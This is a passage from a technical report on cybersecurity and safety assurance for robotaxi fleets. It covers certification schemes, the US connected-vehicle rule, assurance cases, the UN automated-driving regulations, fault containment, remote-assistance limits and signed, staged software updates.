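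There would be three kinds of certificate. The first covers critical products, such as a car's communication unit, which an accredited laboratory would examine and attack. This evaluation would combine parts of two existing procedures. A full Common Criteria evaluation, which can take months or even years, was considered too expensive for the industry. A cheaper French procedure gives experts 25 days to find a way in, which was considered possibly too weak for a system that can kill people. The second kind covers sites, including remote control centres and developers' premises, after an audit by independent accredited auditors. The third covers the complete service, and an operator could get it only if all the critical products and sites were already certified.

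Product certificates would expire after five years, and certificates for sites and complete services after three. Sites and services would also be audited every year, and product developers would report every month on newly discovered vulnerabilities. A control centre that failed its audit and did not correct the problem would lose its place in the service, and a developer in the same position could not deliver further updates. That is a strong sanction, but it might block an update that repairs a security hole.

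Software updates are a difficulty for the scheme. Bannour and colleagues say that a certificate for one version of a product does not apply to the next if even a single byte of code has changed. They recommend reusing earlier results and repeating only the tests that a change affects, but concede that they cannot yet define exactly how. Robotaxi operators change their software often, so the scheme would depend on a workable method. Bannour and colleagues also expected the first evaluations to fail and planned a trial phase in which services would run under restrictions, for example at low speed. The scheme also had no owner. They listed the French cybersecurity agency, the vehicle approval authority and a car testing organisation as candidates, and urged the partners to settle the matter before the project ended.

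### Country of origin in the United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and federal guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary. The binding federal rule, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in January 2025, concerns who makes the technology. BIS's *Connected Vehicles* says the rule bans the import or sale of connected vehicles, and of certain hardware and software for them, if they have a sufficient link to China or Russia. The software ban took effect on 17 March 2026 and covers automated driving software as well as the software that connects a vehicle, according to DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026). A company can still sell if it qualifies for a general authorization or obtains a specific one. BIS's *General Authorization No. 1 (Amended)* (2026), last updated in June, says importers of connectivity hardware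 who fall outside it may apply for a specific authorization, with evidence of their own checks.

Polestar, a Swedish electric car brand that the Chinese group Geely controls, applied for a specific authorization and did not get one. Polestar (2026) announced on 25 June that it could not sell cars in the United States from model year 2027, though it would sell its existing stock and continue to support customers. It reported the refusal again in the half-year results it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 3 September, according to DIGITIMES's *BIS blocks Polestar authorization, forcing new vehicles out of US market* (2026). Polestar builds the cars it sells in the United States outside China, the Polestar 3 in South Carolina and the Polestar 4 in South Korea, as Isidore (2026) reported in *Polestar says the Commerce Department is banning US sales of its cars*.

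The department reasons that China or Russia could compel a company to share data or allow remote access to cars in the United States. A carmaker's own TARA handles this threat badly because the analysts would have to suspect their own employer. A carmaker that controls the update channel can reach every car it has sold without a stolen login or special equipment. In that respect, the rule comes closer to addressing the risk to a whole fleet than anything in ISO/SAE 21434's points table.

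But the rule does not require anyone to measure how well a car or a server resists attack. An American operator whose dispatchers share one weak password would comply with it. It is also unclear what would satisfy the officials. A month before they rejected Polestar, they granted an authorization to Volvo, which Geely also controls, as Bloomberg's *Volvo Car Avoids US Ban on Connected Vehicles Tied to China* (2026) reported. Automotive Fleet points out that Polestar shares more platforms and software with other Geely brands, but adds that the department has not published the criteria behind the two decisions. If it did, other companies could learn which safeguards count. *Volvo Wins Approval to Keep Importing Vehicles with 'Connected Car' Technology* reports that lawmakers have proposed making the rule tougher.

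## Assurance cases that join safety and security

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. Engineers use one to explain why all the defences of a robotaxi fleet, taken together, should be enough. A risk rating does not show this because it grades one threat at a time, and neither does a certificate under ISO/SAE 21434, which confirms that a company follows certain procedures. Carmakers already write safety cases to comply with ISO 26262, and ISO/SAE 21434 requires a similar case for cybersecurity. A fleet needs both arguments in one place because either a fault or an intruder can stop a hundred cars on a ring road, and the people stuck behind them are in the same danger either way.

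### Claim, argument, evidence and defeater

A claim is a statement that the engineers want others to accept, such as "the brakes will not fail completely". It is usually too broad to test, so they split it into smaller and smaller subclaims until they can support each one with evidence, such as a test result or a code review. The argument explains why the claim is true if the subclaims are true. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (Mohamad, 2021) shows part of a case for a supermarket's computer system, in which the argument covers the system's information assets one by one. This step works only if the list of assets is complete, and a good case states that assumption explicitly.

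A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. For the car with two braking channels, the claim that both will hardly ever fail together rests on measured failure rates and on the argument that the channels are independent. A shared power supply would be a defeater, because losing it could disable both channels even if the measured rates are correct. The engineers can show that the supplies are separate, change the design or weaken the claim. If they can do none of these, they should record the defeater as an unresolved doubt.

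Assurance cases commonly use one of two notations, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). GSN draws claims as "goals" and evidence as "solutions", and uses "strategy" boxes to show how a claim is split into subclaims. It also has boxes for context, which defines the terms in a claim, and separate boxes for assumptions, which make them easier to find. CAE has fewer kinds of box. Its argument box sits between a claim and its subclaims and holds the justification for that step, which makes the reasoning harder to leave out. Engineers can redraw most cases from one notation into the other, or write them as plain text, but doing so doesn't strengthen a weak argument.

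### What attack does to a safety case

TIGARS, a British and Japanese research project on the assurance of autonomous road vehicles, studied how the possibility of deliberate attack affects a safety case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, call a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing without a consideration of the impact of security". Engineers used to leave security out because they built safety systems from special hardware and software that ordinary malware would not run on, and kept those systems apart from outside networks. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this separation is often a myth, and that autonomous vehicles rely on data and software of uncertain origin that were not designed for such critical work.

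One reason to join safety and security in an assurance case is that a safety argument depends on assumptions about how the world usually behaves. An attacker can deliberately make one of these assumptions false, such as the assumption that the brake channels are independent.

Bloomfield and colleagues call their approach security-informed safety. They list nine issues that a safety case must address. These issues and the project's guidance on risk assessment affect every part of the case.

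| Part of the case | What the possibility of attack adds |
|---|---|
| System description | More systems and more people can affect safety, so the boundary may have to move outwards |
| Claims | Safety, security and resilience requirements may conflict |
| Argument | An attacker may defeat several safety barriers that the engineers treated as independent |
| Evidence | Suppliers may deliver compromised parts, and the evidence itself may not be trustworthy |
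| Lifetime | Defences weaken as attackers improve, and each security patch changes the design |

In the first row, the analysis is no longer limited to the vehicle. Engineers also have to include the dispatch server if someone could use it to cause harm.

The project tried its ideas on a converted Yamaha golf cart, meant as a taxi on private land, which detected obstacles and controlled its own speed. The team compared the cart's development with PAS 11281, a 2018 British code of practice on how security affects safety in connected vehicles. Adelard, the consultancy that led the project, had also developed the code. The cart's makers had done only preliminary work on security, which is normal for a research vehicle, but the team expected industry to find the code challenging too.

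The cart's tests show that evidence can mislead even without an attack. In one test, the cart ran on rollers in a laboratory, facing a panel with a picture of the back of a car. The software often identified the whole panel as a bed, probably because the picture had so much white space around it. Laboratory testing also showed that after a single braking instruction, the cart had to stop completely before it could accelerate again. Neither problem had appeared in the virtual simulator, where timing also varied so much between runs that the team couldn't repeat a test exactly. An assurance case that cited only the simulator results would have given a false impression of the cart, even though the evidence was true.

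### One analysis or two

A company can analyse safety and security separately and let the two teams exchange results. The car industry's standards lead to roughly this arrangement. The hazard analysis under ISO 26262 supplies the harms, and the threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434 supplies deliberate ways of causing them. Each team keeps its own experts and methods and produces the documents its auditors expect. But each team passes on only what it thinks the other needs, and conflicts may come up late. For example, security engineers may want a robotaxi's doors to open only for its passenger, while safety engineers want anyone to be able to open them after a crash. One of the seven steps in the TIGARS risk assessment process is to find and settle such conflicts before the detailed analysis begins.

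The alternative is to analyse safety and security together. For the golf cart, the team used a hazard and operability study (Hazops), a method that safety engineers have long applied to industrial plants. The analysts take each data flow and ask what would happen if it stopped, came late or carried a wrong value. In the security-informed version, security experts join the group and deliberate acts count as possible causes. The analysts assumed a skilled attacker with expert knowledge of the vehicle, since anybody can buy a vehicle that is on sale and practise on it. This assumption is stricter than the approach in the points table of ISO/SAE 21434, which rates an attack as less feasible if it requires knowledge that is hard to obtain.

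One entry concerns the camera. The cart makes an emergency stop when no image arrives, and the hazard is that it stops too often. The analysts listed two causes, a hardware failure and someone tampering with the lens. They recommended checking that the camera is sending pictures and that the pictures are good enough, which would help in both cases. A joint analysis saves work here, because separate safety and security teams would probably have specified two sets of checks. Years before robotaxis stalled at junctions in San Francisco, the analysts also found that false data sent to the part that sets the target speed could make the cart brake in the middle of a junction or drive into an obstacle that its laser sensor had already detected.

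These results come from one experimental cart, on which the team carried out only the preliminary risk analysis, one of the seven steps in its method. The study concentrated on three connections between parts inside the cart and did not cover dispatch servers or remote staff.

STPA, the hazard analysis that goes with the STAMP accident model, starts from control instead of data flows. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw who controls what, and take each command in turn. They then ask about four ways in which it could be unsafe. For an avoidance area around a fire, the answers might be:

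- The back end does not send it, and cars drive into the fire.
- The back end sends it when there is no fire, and cars crowd into the surrounding streets.
- The back end sends it too late, when cars are already inside and turn round in front of the fire engines.
- The back end keeps it in force too long, and people in the area cannot get a ride out.

The analysts look for causes only after this. STPA-Sec, a security variant of STPA, includes intruders among the causes. In the second case, the cause could be an intruder with a stolen login, but a tired employee or a software bug could do the same harm. Limiting the size of an avoidance area would help against all three.

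STPA-Sec seems the better starting point for a fleet, because its control diagram includes the back end as a controller from the outset and the analysis treats a command to 4,000 cars as one item. Pimentel and Guska's model of a junction takes this approach, but it was only a paper study. TIGARS left a comparison of STPA-Sec with security-informed Hazops for later work, so this preference rests on reasoning, not on a trial in which two teams analyse the same fleet and compare findings.

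### A claim about the whole fleet

Suppose an operator with 4,000 robotaxis wants to claim that no single compromise can stop the whole fleet in traffic. The assurance case's context must define the terms of that claim. Here, a compromise means an intruder controls one login, one server, one supplier's component or one car, and "in traffic" means stopped in a live lane for two minutes or more. The operator then argues the claim separately for each route by which a stop could reach many cars.

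| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A. No login can stop more than 100 cars | Hired testers try to exceed the limit with a stolen login |
| B. A car that loses the back end leaves the traffic lane before it stops | Engineers cut the link during trials on many kinds of road |
| C. No software or map release reaches more than 100 cars on its first day | Release records, and a trial with a deliberately faulty map |
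| D. Secrets taken from one car do not work on another | A laboratory attacks the computer of a scrapped car, and engineers supply a formal proof about how the cars handle keys |

The argument in the table can fail if one sign-in system guards both the dispatch software and the tool that releases updates. An intruder who controls that system can create new logins, and 40 logins at 100 cars each reach all 4,000. The testers' result for subclaim A is still true, because they stole one login and could stop only 100 cars with it. Subclaim C fails at the same time, since the intruder can also change the release schedule. This defeater is a common-cause failure inside the argument. To answer it, the operator could have each car require a second signature, made with a key that the sign-in system cannot reach, for any stopping command or release, and then test that cars refuse commands without one.

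The other defeater concerns subclaim B. Suppose the engineers cut the link 1,000 times, one car at a time, and the car left the lane in 990 cases. That suggests that a lost back end would leave about 40 of the 4,000 cars in traffic. But suppose also that only ten of the trials took place on elevated roads, where there is nowhere to pull over, and that these were the ten that failed. If a tenth of the fleet is on such roads in the evening rush hour, losing the back end then would strand 400 cars. More trials with the same mix of roads would not reveal this, because they would give the same low average failure rate.

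The operator probably can't refute the second defeater without changing where the cars drive. The original claim still holds, though, because 400 cars are not the whole fleet. It would also have held during the Wuhan outage, which stopped only some of Baidu's cars there. An official who reads such a case should therefore ask for the top claim to state a number of cars, and preferably the kind of road. A claim such as "No single compromise can leave more than 40 cars standing in traffic" is harder to prove but much more useful to a fire department.

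### When one vehicle's case depends on another's

So far the case has had one author. Platooning shows what happens when it has several. A platoon is a line of lorries that drive close together to save fuel, each braking as soon as the lorry ahead announces by radio that it is braking. If both drive at speed v, the leader brakes at a rate a₁, the follower at a₂, and the message takes t seconds to have an effect, a follower with the weaker brakes needs a gap of at least

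v·t + v²/(2a₂) − v²/(2a₁).

If two vehicles are travelling at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), and the leader brakes at 7 m/s² while the follower brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 seconds, the follower needs a gap of about 8.1 metres to avoid a collision. A 10-metre gap is therefore enough. With that gap, the follower would hit the leader if the leader braked at 8 m/s², which requires 12.5 metres, or if the delay rose to 0.5 seconds, which requires 17 metres.

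When a lorry closely follows one from another maker, its safety case depends on facts about the leader's brakes and the radio link that its own maker cannot establish. One remedy is a conditional certificate, which holds only while the other vehicle meets certain guarantees. The leader would guarantee never to brake harder than 7 m/s², the follower would require this guarantee before closing up, and both would check the conditions while driving and widen the gap if one failed. Security adds the condition that the guarantee is true. A lorry with valid credentials and altered software could guarantee a limit of 7 m/s² but brake at 8, so the follower also has to measure the leader's braking. By the time it measures 8 m/s², it may be too late to avoid a collision.

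Vierhauser, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, in *Interlocking Safety Cases for Unmanned Autonomous Systems in Shared Airspaces*, proposed a similar arrangement for drones. The airspace operator's case lists its assumptions about every drone, each drone has its own case, and the two connect at agreed points. The operator also monitors the drones in case one does not fly as described in its case. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a project of the American defence research agency DARPA that would go further by replacing provisional evidence from the design stage with measurements from the running system. In a platoon, the delay that the lorries measure on that road would replace the assumed delay of 0.1 seconds.

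TIGARS listed combining the assurance cases of bought-in subsystems as an open gap, and robotaxis have this problem even when they don't drive in platoons. The car's case may assume that the back end sends only genuine advice, while the back end's case may assume that the car rejects bad advice. Each case looks sound by itself, but if each assumption stands in for a missing check, nothing stops false advice. An assessor who sees only one of the cases cannot discover this.

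### What Volvo's engineers wanted

Mohamad studied security cases with two Swedish companies, Volvo Cars and the lorry maker Volvo, aiming to help companies decide whether a product is secure enough to release. The researchers reviewed regulations, standards and guidance from the European Union, the United States and China, and found 13 documents that explicitly or implicitly required a security case, or that a company could satisfy more easily with one. They also used a workshop, a survey and interviews to study how a carmaker's own staff would use a security case, and identified 13 uses across the whole life of a vehicle and many different jobs.

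The researchers then reviewed the published methods for building security cases. They found many, but none that considered the constraints of the car industry, and little on how to check the quality of a case. One method builds the argument in layers but does not cover evidence, so someone could use it to complete a case without testing anything.

CASCADE, Mohamad and colleagues' method for building security assurance cases, starts from the assets that need protection and follows the requirements of ISO/SAE 21434. A "black-hat" part of the case sets out how an attacker might harm those assets. The case also includes claims about its own quality, for example that the analysts have found every relevant asset. Security experts at a large carmaker reviewed the method on an example taken from the standard. They judged that it fitted the way the company already worked and could probably grow to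 cover its complex products. This evidence is favourable but limited, because it consists of experts' opinions of a worked example. Nobody has compared the security of products developed with and without such a case.

### Bias, cost and age

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to conclude that it is. In 2006, for example, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. This bias is more dangerous when a system can be attacked, because intruders look for the weaknesses that a confident author overlooks.

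Defenders of assurance cases answer that a written argument at least gives sceptics something to attack, and some have tried to make sceptical review part of writing the case. Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby proposed a stricter method, Assurance 2.0, in 2020. They want the subclaims at each step of the argument to guarantee the claim, so that any gap has to appear as a further subclaim. Whoever writes the case must also look for defeaters and keep the refuted ones in it, so that reviewers can see what was considered. Doubts that nobody can remove stay on a list, and someone has to judge whether they matter.

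Assurance 2.0 also asks how well a piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. One measure is the ratio

P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

An assurance case might claim that the fleet's fallback software contains no flaw that a rare kind of outage could trigger. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a test result is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. If a car passes a trial under an ordinary outage, the ratio is close to 1, because the car would have passed with or without the flaw. For a pass under the rare kind of outage, the ratio is high. An author inclined to believe the claim might cite a thousand ordinary passes, but calculating the ratio shows how little each one supports it. The calculation can't help with outages that nobody has imagined, and finding those still depends on critics whose experience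 differs from the authors'.

Cost is also a fair objection. Bloomfield and colleagues note that many of the decisions rely on expert judgement and that the industry needs more people trained for the work. A full case for a fleet would also need evidence from suppliers who may not want to share it. Using a case for several of the 13 purposes Mohamad collected, such as design, purchasing and release decisions, makes it cost less per use than one written for an inspector. CASCADE also puts arguments that apply to every product, such as those about company policy, in a part that teams can reuse. Fleet operators can use one case for thousands of identical cars, though any error in it would apply to all of them.

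Assurance cases also go out of date, sometimes as soon as a new attack is published. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing the hazard analysis periodically and whenever a safety-related component changes or new threat information appears. They argue that a case should include the claim that the deployed system will continue to perform as required, which forces its writers to explain how the company will notice and respond to problems. A fleet that receives frequent updates needs a partly automated review. For instance, each piece of evidence could be labelled with the software version it came from, so that a new release marks the affected subclaims as open until someone repeats the tests.

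### The safety case in the UN rules

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because the forum's members belong to two different agreements. Regulation No. 185, under the 1958 agreement on type approval, binds the countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether and how to use it.

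Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that they had six months to object, so the regulation should take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country that signed the second agreement, including the United States, is expected to start adopting all or part of the text or explain in writing why it cannot. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, has also begun to update its voluntary guidance and may add chapters on safety cases and remote assistance. China's representative told the forum that China's national rules would follow the template and add more detailed provisions.

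Both versions centre on the safety case. A manufacturer must show through claims, arguments and evidence that its automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, and after launch it must monitor the vehicles and report serious events. Under the binding version, a type approval authority reviews the case. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This gives the reviewer a lot of power but also a hard job, because type approval authorities have more practice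 measuring braking distances than finding defeaters missing from a long argument.

The rules add little of their own on cybersecurity. Systems must include cybersecurity and software update capabilities, and where Regulation 155 applies, reports about cyber incidents must be consistent with it. One proposal for the accompanying guidance would widen the duty to report from a compromised control unit in the car to any threat identified to such a unit. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records that the same proposal would delete manipulation of the system's control channel from the list of examples. Of the listed examples, that one is closest to an intruder sending false orders through dispatch without touching any computer in the car.

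Fleets get even less coverage. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one, remote termination, which disables the automated driving features until someone lifts the order. It is a sensible emergency measure, but also the command an intruder would most like to send to every car at once. In April 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that an operator hit by a cyberattack could send such unauthorised requests. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) explains that the existing rules don't cover this because they oblige manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers, and a fleet operator is a customer. The United Kingdom wants manufacturers to identify the risks that operators pose and to tell operators the minimum security their workstations need. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the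 duties in the new rules extend along the supply chain to software developers and service providers. That helps with a contractor like the one in Kaspersky's audit, but not with a customer.

The comparison with a human driver also applies only to individual vehicles. One server failure could stop thousands of autonomous vehicles in the same minute, which does not happen with human drivers. A manufacturer could include a claim about the whole fleet in its safety case, and an authority could ask for one, but neither could use a competent and careful driver as the standard for how often such stops are acceptable.

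The guidance may also excuse a stop like those in Wuhan. The UN texts call the minimal risk condition a "mitigated risk condition". Under wording that the drafting group discussed in July, a system fails to reach it when it does not respond as the manufacturer's safety case describes. The group removed provisions about where the car stops and postponed the question of stopping places that contribute to a collision (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If a safety case described stopping in the lane as the response to a lost connection, a car that halted in the fast lane would have responded as described. The authority that reviews the safety case would have to object beforehand, and it would need to consider what happens when a hundred cars stop this way.

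The United Kingdom has suggested sorting remote functions into four groups, which are termination, fleet management, assistance and driving. It has also raised possible requirements for how a car should perform when expected remote support does not come, as happened in San Francisco. A new working group will consider these questions, along with connectivity and the content of the safety case. It is due to first meet in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and to deliver its proposals by January 2029, a year after Waymo expects to have 20,000 cars.

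## Keeping a compromise from spreading through the fleet

An intruder might gain control of one part of a robotaxi fleet, such as a car's entertainment screen, a remote agent's account or the computer that builds new software. How many cars the intruder can then harm depends on fault containment, which is design that stops a fault or compromise in one unit from spreading to others. Engineers can put barriers inside each car, between the cars and the back end, and between groups of cars. An assurance case needs evidence that each barrier holds. So far, that evidence is much better for some software inside the car than for anything outside it.

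### From the screen to the steering

Kaspersky's researchers found a path from a carmaker's servers into its cars' internal network. A barrier inside the car should block the last step of such a path. Having no connection at all would be safest, but the ADS needs routes, maps and advice from outside, so the barrier has to let some messages through.

Tangermann's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* reports that Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice-president of vehicle engineering, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that the controls for accelerating, stopping and steering sit in "a core embedded central layer that cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle". This seems to conflict with Tesla's letter to Senator Markey, which lets remote staff drive a slow-moving car directly as a last resort. Both statements can be true if the remote worker's commands reach the driving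 software as requests and only that software operates the wheels. The barrier is then a program that decides which requests to accept. An intruder can look for bugs in that program, a risk that having no physical connection would avoid.

Moravy's evidence was that Tesla takes part in hacking events and pays people to try to get into its cars. Such tests are stronger evidence than a company's own checks because the testers gain by succeeding. But they show only what those testers found in the time they had, and attacking a parked car at an event does not test dispatch or the remote workers' computers.

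When several programs share one chip, software keeps them separate. The memory protection called for in ISO 26262 works well against accidental bugs, but the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, controls that protection, so an intruder who takes over the kernel can switch it off. Testing can't show that a kernel has no exploitable bug, because nobody can try every input.

### What a proof covers

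A mathematical proof can cover every input. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. In 2009 its developers published a computer-checked proof that the code meets its specification. Later proofs showed that a program cannot read or change another program's data without permission. If a robotaxi ran its entertainment software and route planner on one chip above such a kernel, an intruder with full control of the entertainment software still could not alter the planner's memory.

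The proof holds only under assumptions, and a car can violate any of them.

| What the proof assumes | How a robotaxi might violate it |
|---|---|
| The chip behaves as its manual describes | An attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to make the chip skip a check |
| No device gets round the kernel | A network chip writes directly into memory |
| The engineers set the permissions correctly | Somebody lets the map program write to the planner's memory to save time |
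| The specification forbids everything harmful | False advice arrives by a route that the specification allows |
| The car runs the software that the engineers proved | An update replaces it |

False advice is the most serious of these for a fleet. The planner has to accept trip orders from the communication software, so a kernel that works perfectly will still pass on a false order sent from a stolen dispatch login. The proof shows that the intruder can't enter by any other route, so engineers have far fewer routes to guard, though still some.

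A kernel is also only one layer. Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in the DARPA-funded project *DesCert*, argue that the claims for a piece of software must cover its requirements, design and code as well as the hardware, network and libraries beneath it. Somebody also has to show that the compiler correctly turned the source code into instructions for the chip. Their tools include labels on data, which let a checking program reject code that confuses, for example, encrypted and unencrypted messages. Robotaxi engineers could label all advice from the back end "unchecked" in the same way. Software that passed such advice straight to the steering would then fail the check before it reached a car.

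### A firewall in the wrong place

A barrier can also cause an accident by blocking a message the car needs. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (Dantas and Nigam, 2021) warns that this risk depends on where engineers put a firewall, which lets only approved messages through. In its headlamp example, taken from ISO/SAE 21434, the driver's switch sends a request to a body controller, which passes it to the power switch that feeds the lamps. A gateway connects the body controller to the diagnostic port and to the navigation unit, which has mobile and Bluetooth links.

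Suppose an intruder could come in over the mobile link and turn the lamps off at night, a hazard rated ASIL C. A firewall just before the power switch would catch false commands from any route, but the driver's genuine requests pass through that point too. If the firewall closes the channel when too many messages arrive, an intruder could flood it and block the driver's request for light, so the firewall would help cause the hazard it was meant to prevent. A firewall between the gateway and the body controller would filter only traffic from outside, so the driver would keep control of the lamps even if the firewall blocked everything.

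Even in the better position, the firewall has a gap, because the body controller also receives its software updates through the gateway. The engineers can't close that route, so they have to make sure only genuine updates get through.

Dantas and Nigam built a tool that searches for such conflicts. They describe ten common designs, including firewalls and watchdogs, in a formal language. A logic solver determines which parts an intruder can reach and which defences could cause a failure. The solver works from a diagram of the car, so it cannot account for connections the diagram omits.

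Robotaxis have the same difficulty with avoidance areas. A firewall that blocks floods of messages from the back end could also block an order to avoid a street where there is a fire, because the back end is likely to send the most messages during an emergency. These orders need their own channel, or at least reserved capacity on the ordinary one.

### What the back end can ask of a car

At the same hearing, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that remote staff "provide guidance" as one more input to the car, which always does the driving itself. Senator Markey objected that the information the staff receive could be out of date. He also thought hostile actors might physically seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles".

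If Waymo's design works as Peña described it, people who seized a centre could do less than that. They could answer only the cars that asked for help, and the ADS could reject their answers. If they occupied 20 desks and gave one bad answer per desk every minute, they would reach at most 1,200 cars in an hour, and only if that many asked. A person who can send unrequested commands from a script has no such limit. So it matters a great deal whether the car or the back end starts an exchange, and the back end starts several of them.

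| Message | Who starts it | Harm if it is false | What would limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice about a lane | The car | One car chooses the wrong lane | The ADS checks it against the sensors |
| Prompt to creep off a fast road | An agent | One car moves into traffic | A speed limit of 2 miles per hour |
| Avoidance area | The back end | Many cars crowd into other streets | A maximum size and an expiry time |
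| Pull over and park | The back end | Every trip ends at once | Cars stop only at the kerb |

California's two-minute rule requires an avoidance-area message to reach the whole fleet, so the operator can only limit what the message does. Only the first two limits in the table's last column come from Waymo's own descriptions, and the others are suggestions. The public evidence for this barrier is mostly testimony and letters, although TÜV SÜD has audited Waymo's remote assistance programme.

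Rules differ on whether to allow remote driving. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, a standard for slow level 4 vehicles on fixed routes, separates remote monitoring, assistance and driving, and allows remote driving only under very limited conditions. A local law in Chongqing, in force since 1 November 2026, expressly provides for safety officers to take over a vehicle through a cloud platform, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide whose compiler used language models and warns that it is not authoritative. A takeover function can free a stuck car quickly, but it also gives an intruder a way to send steering commands, which Aurora's trucks don't accept from anyone.

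### When the link fails

Limits on commands protect a car from a hostile back end, but the car also needs a way to manage without a back end. China has now written this into a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, which covers level 3 and level 4 systems. According to the commentary that 凤凰网科技 published after the Wuhan stoppage, the approval draft of June 2026 required the car's own system to carry out a reasonable control strategy when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and did not allow it to leave the problem to remote staff. Internet Info Agency (2026) describes the draft as requiring level 4 systems to manage risk without relying on remote assistance for the driving itself.

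China published the final standard for L3/L4 automated driving systems on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. Under the June draft, models that already had approval would have until 1 August 2028 to comply. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reported on 1 September that the final text was available. The standard specifies when a car must begin a minimum-risk strategy and how it must carry one out. Inspectors assess the company, review its safety case and run confirmatory tests, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. A Baidu company was among the organisations that drafted the standard.

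Much depends on which strategies inspectors accept as reasonable when a car loses its connection, since even a car that stops in the fast lane has, in a sense, handled the loss without outside help. The confirmatory tests would be more useful if inspectors cut the connection on an elevated road as well as on a quiet street.

Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration cars, in force since 30 October 2026, require human backup. A company must send staff to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes. It must also have one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with approval. With one officer for every three cars, if every car needed help at once, as in the earlier example of Waymo's agents, the last car would wait three minutes instead of 43. That would contain the backlog, but a fleet of 4,000 cars would need more than 1,300 officers on duty. The 15-minute rule suits a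 single breakdown better than a mass stoppage, because a hundred cars that stopped together would need up to a hundred crews.

A fallback is a good candidate for formal proof because it has less to do than the ADS. It has to detect that something is missing, choose among a few responses and carry out the choice. Shankar and colleagues tried their method on a fallback module from ArduCopter, the software of a small drone. The module detects problems such as a low battery, a lost GPS signal and communication trouble, and decides which to deal with first. They analysed the module's requirements with a model checker, a program that searches a mathematical model for states that break a stated rule. A robotaxi's task is harder because it has to find a gap at the kerb among moving cars. Engineers could prove that the logic for deciding to pull over is correct, but they would still have to test the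 manoeuvre.

### Who signs an update

A software update can replace every barrier described so far, so a car must check who sent it. The operator signs each release with a secret key, and the car checks the signature with a matching public key that it already holds. If the operator uses only one signing key, whoever steals it can install anything in every car.

Uptane, an open design for vehicle updates, uses two repositories. The image repository holds the software, and its signing keys stay offline. The director repository decides which car should get which release, so it and its keys must be online. A car installs a release only if both repositories have signed for it. An intruder who takes over the director can therefore withhold updates or send a car the wrong release, but can't send software that the operator didn't make. To limit withholding, the repositories also sign dated statements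 of what is current, and a car that stops receiving fresh ones can tell that something is wrong.

A signature shows where software came from, but not whether it is faulty or malicious. The faulty CrowdStrike update did come from CrowdStrike. Malicious code can also carry a valid signature. In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders put their code into a product made by SolarWinds, an American software company, before the company signed it. The code stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation.

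UN Regulation No. 156 makes update security a condition of type approval in the countries that apply it. The manufacturer must have an audited system for managing updates, protect updates against tampering, and assess before each release whether it affects anything covered by the approval. If an installation fails, the car must return to its previous software or reach a safe state. China has a similar standard, GB 44496-2024, which applies to vehicle types submitted for approval from 1 July 2026. Regulation 156 sets no limit on how many cars may receive a release on its first day, so the operator has to decide.

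### 1%, 10%, 100%

Most of that judgement goes into staged release, in which a few cars get the new software before the rest. Take a fleet of 10,000 cars. The operator updates 1% of them and watches for two days, extends the release to 10% and watches for five days, and then updates all 10,000. The first step gives 100 × 2 = 200 car-days of experience and the second gives 1,000 × 5 = 5,000. If a flaw makes cars fail at random, the chance of seeing at least one failure before the full release is

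1 − e^(−n),

where n is the expected number of failures in the two steps together.

| What is wrong with the release | Expected failures, 100 cars | Expected failures, 1,000 cars | Chance of seeing one in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car fails once in 50 days | 4 | 100 | Almost certain |
| A car fails once in 1,000 days | 0.2 | 5 | 99% |
| A car fails once in a million hours | 0.005 | 0.12 | 12% |
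| Malicious code waits ten days | 0 | 0 | None |

Staging works very well on a flaw that makes each car fail once in 50 days on average. If the operator updated all 10,000 cars at once, about 200 would fail on the first day. With staging, the first few failures occur in a group of 100, and the other 9,900 cars never receive the release.

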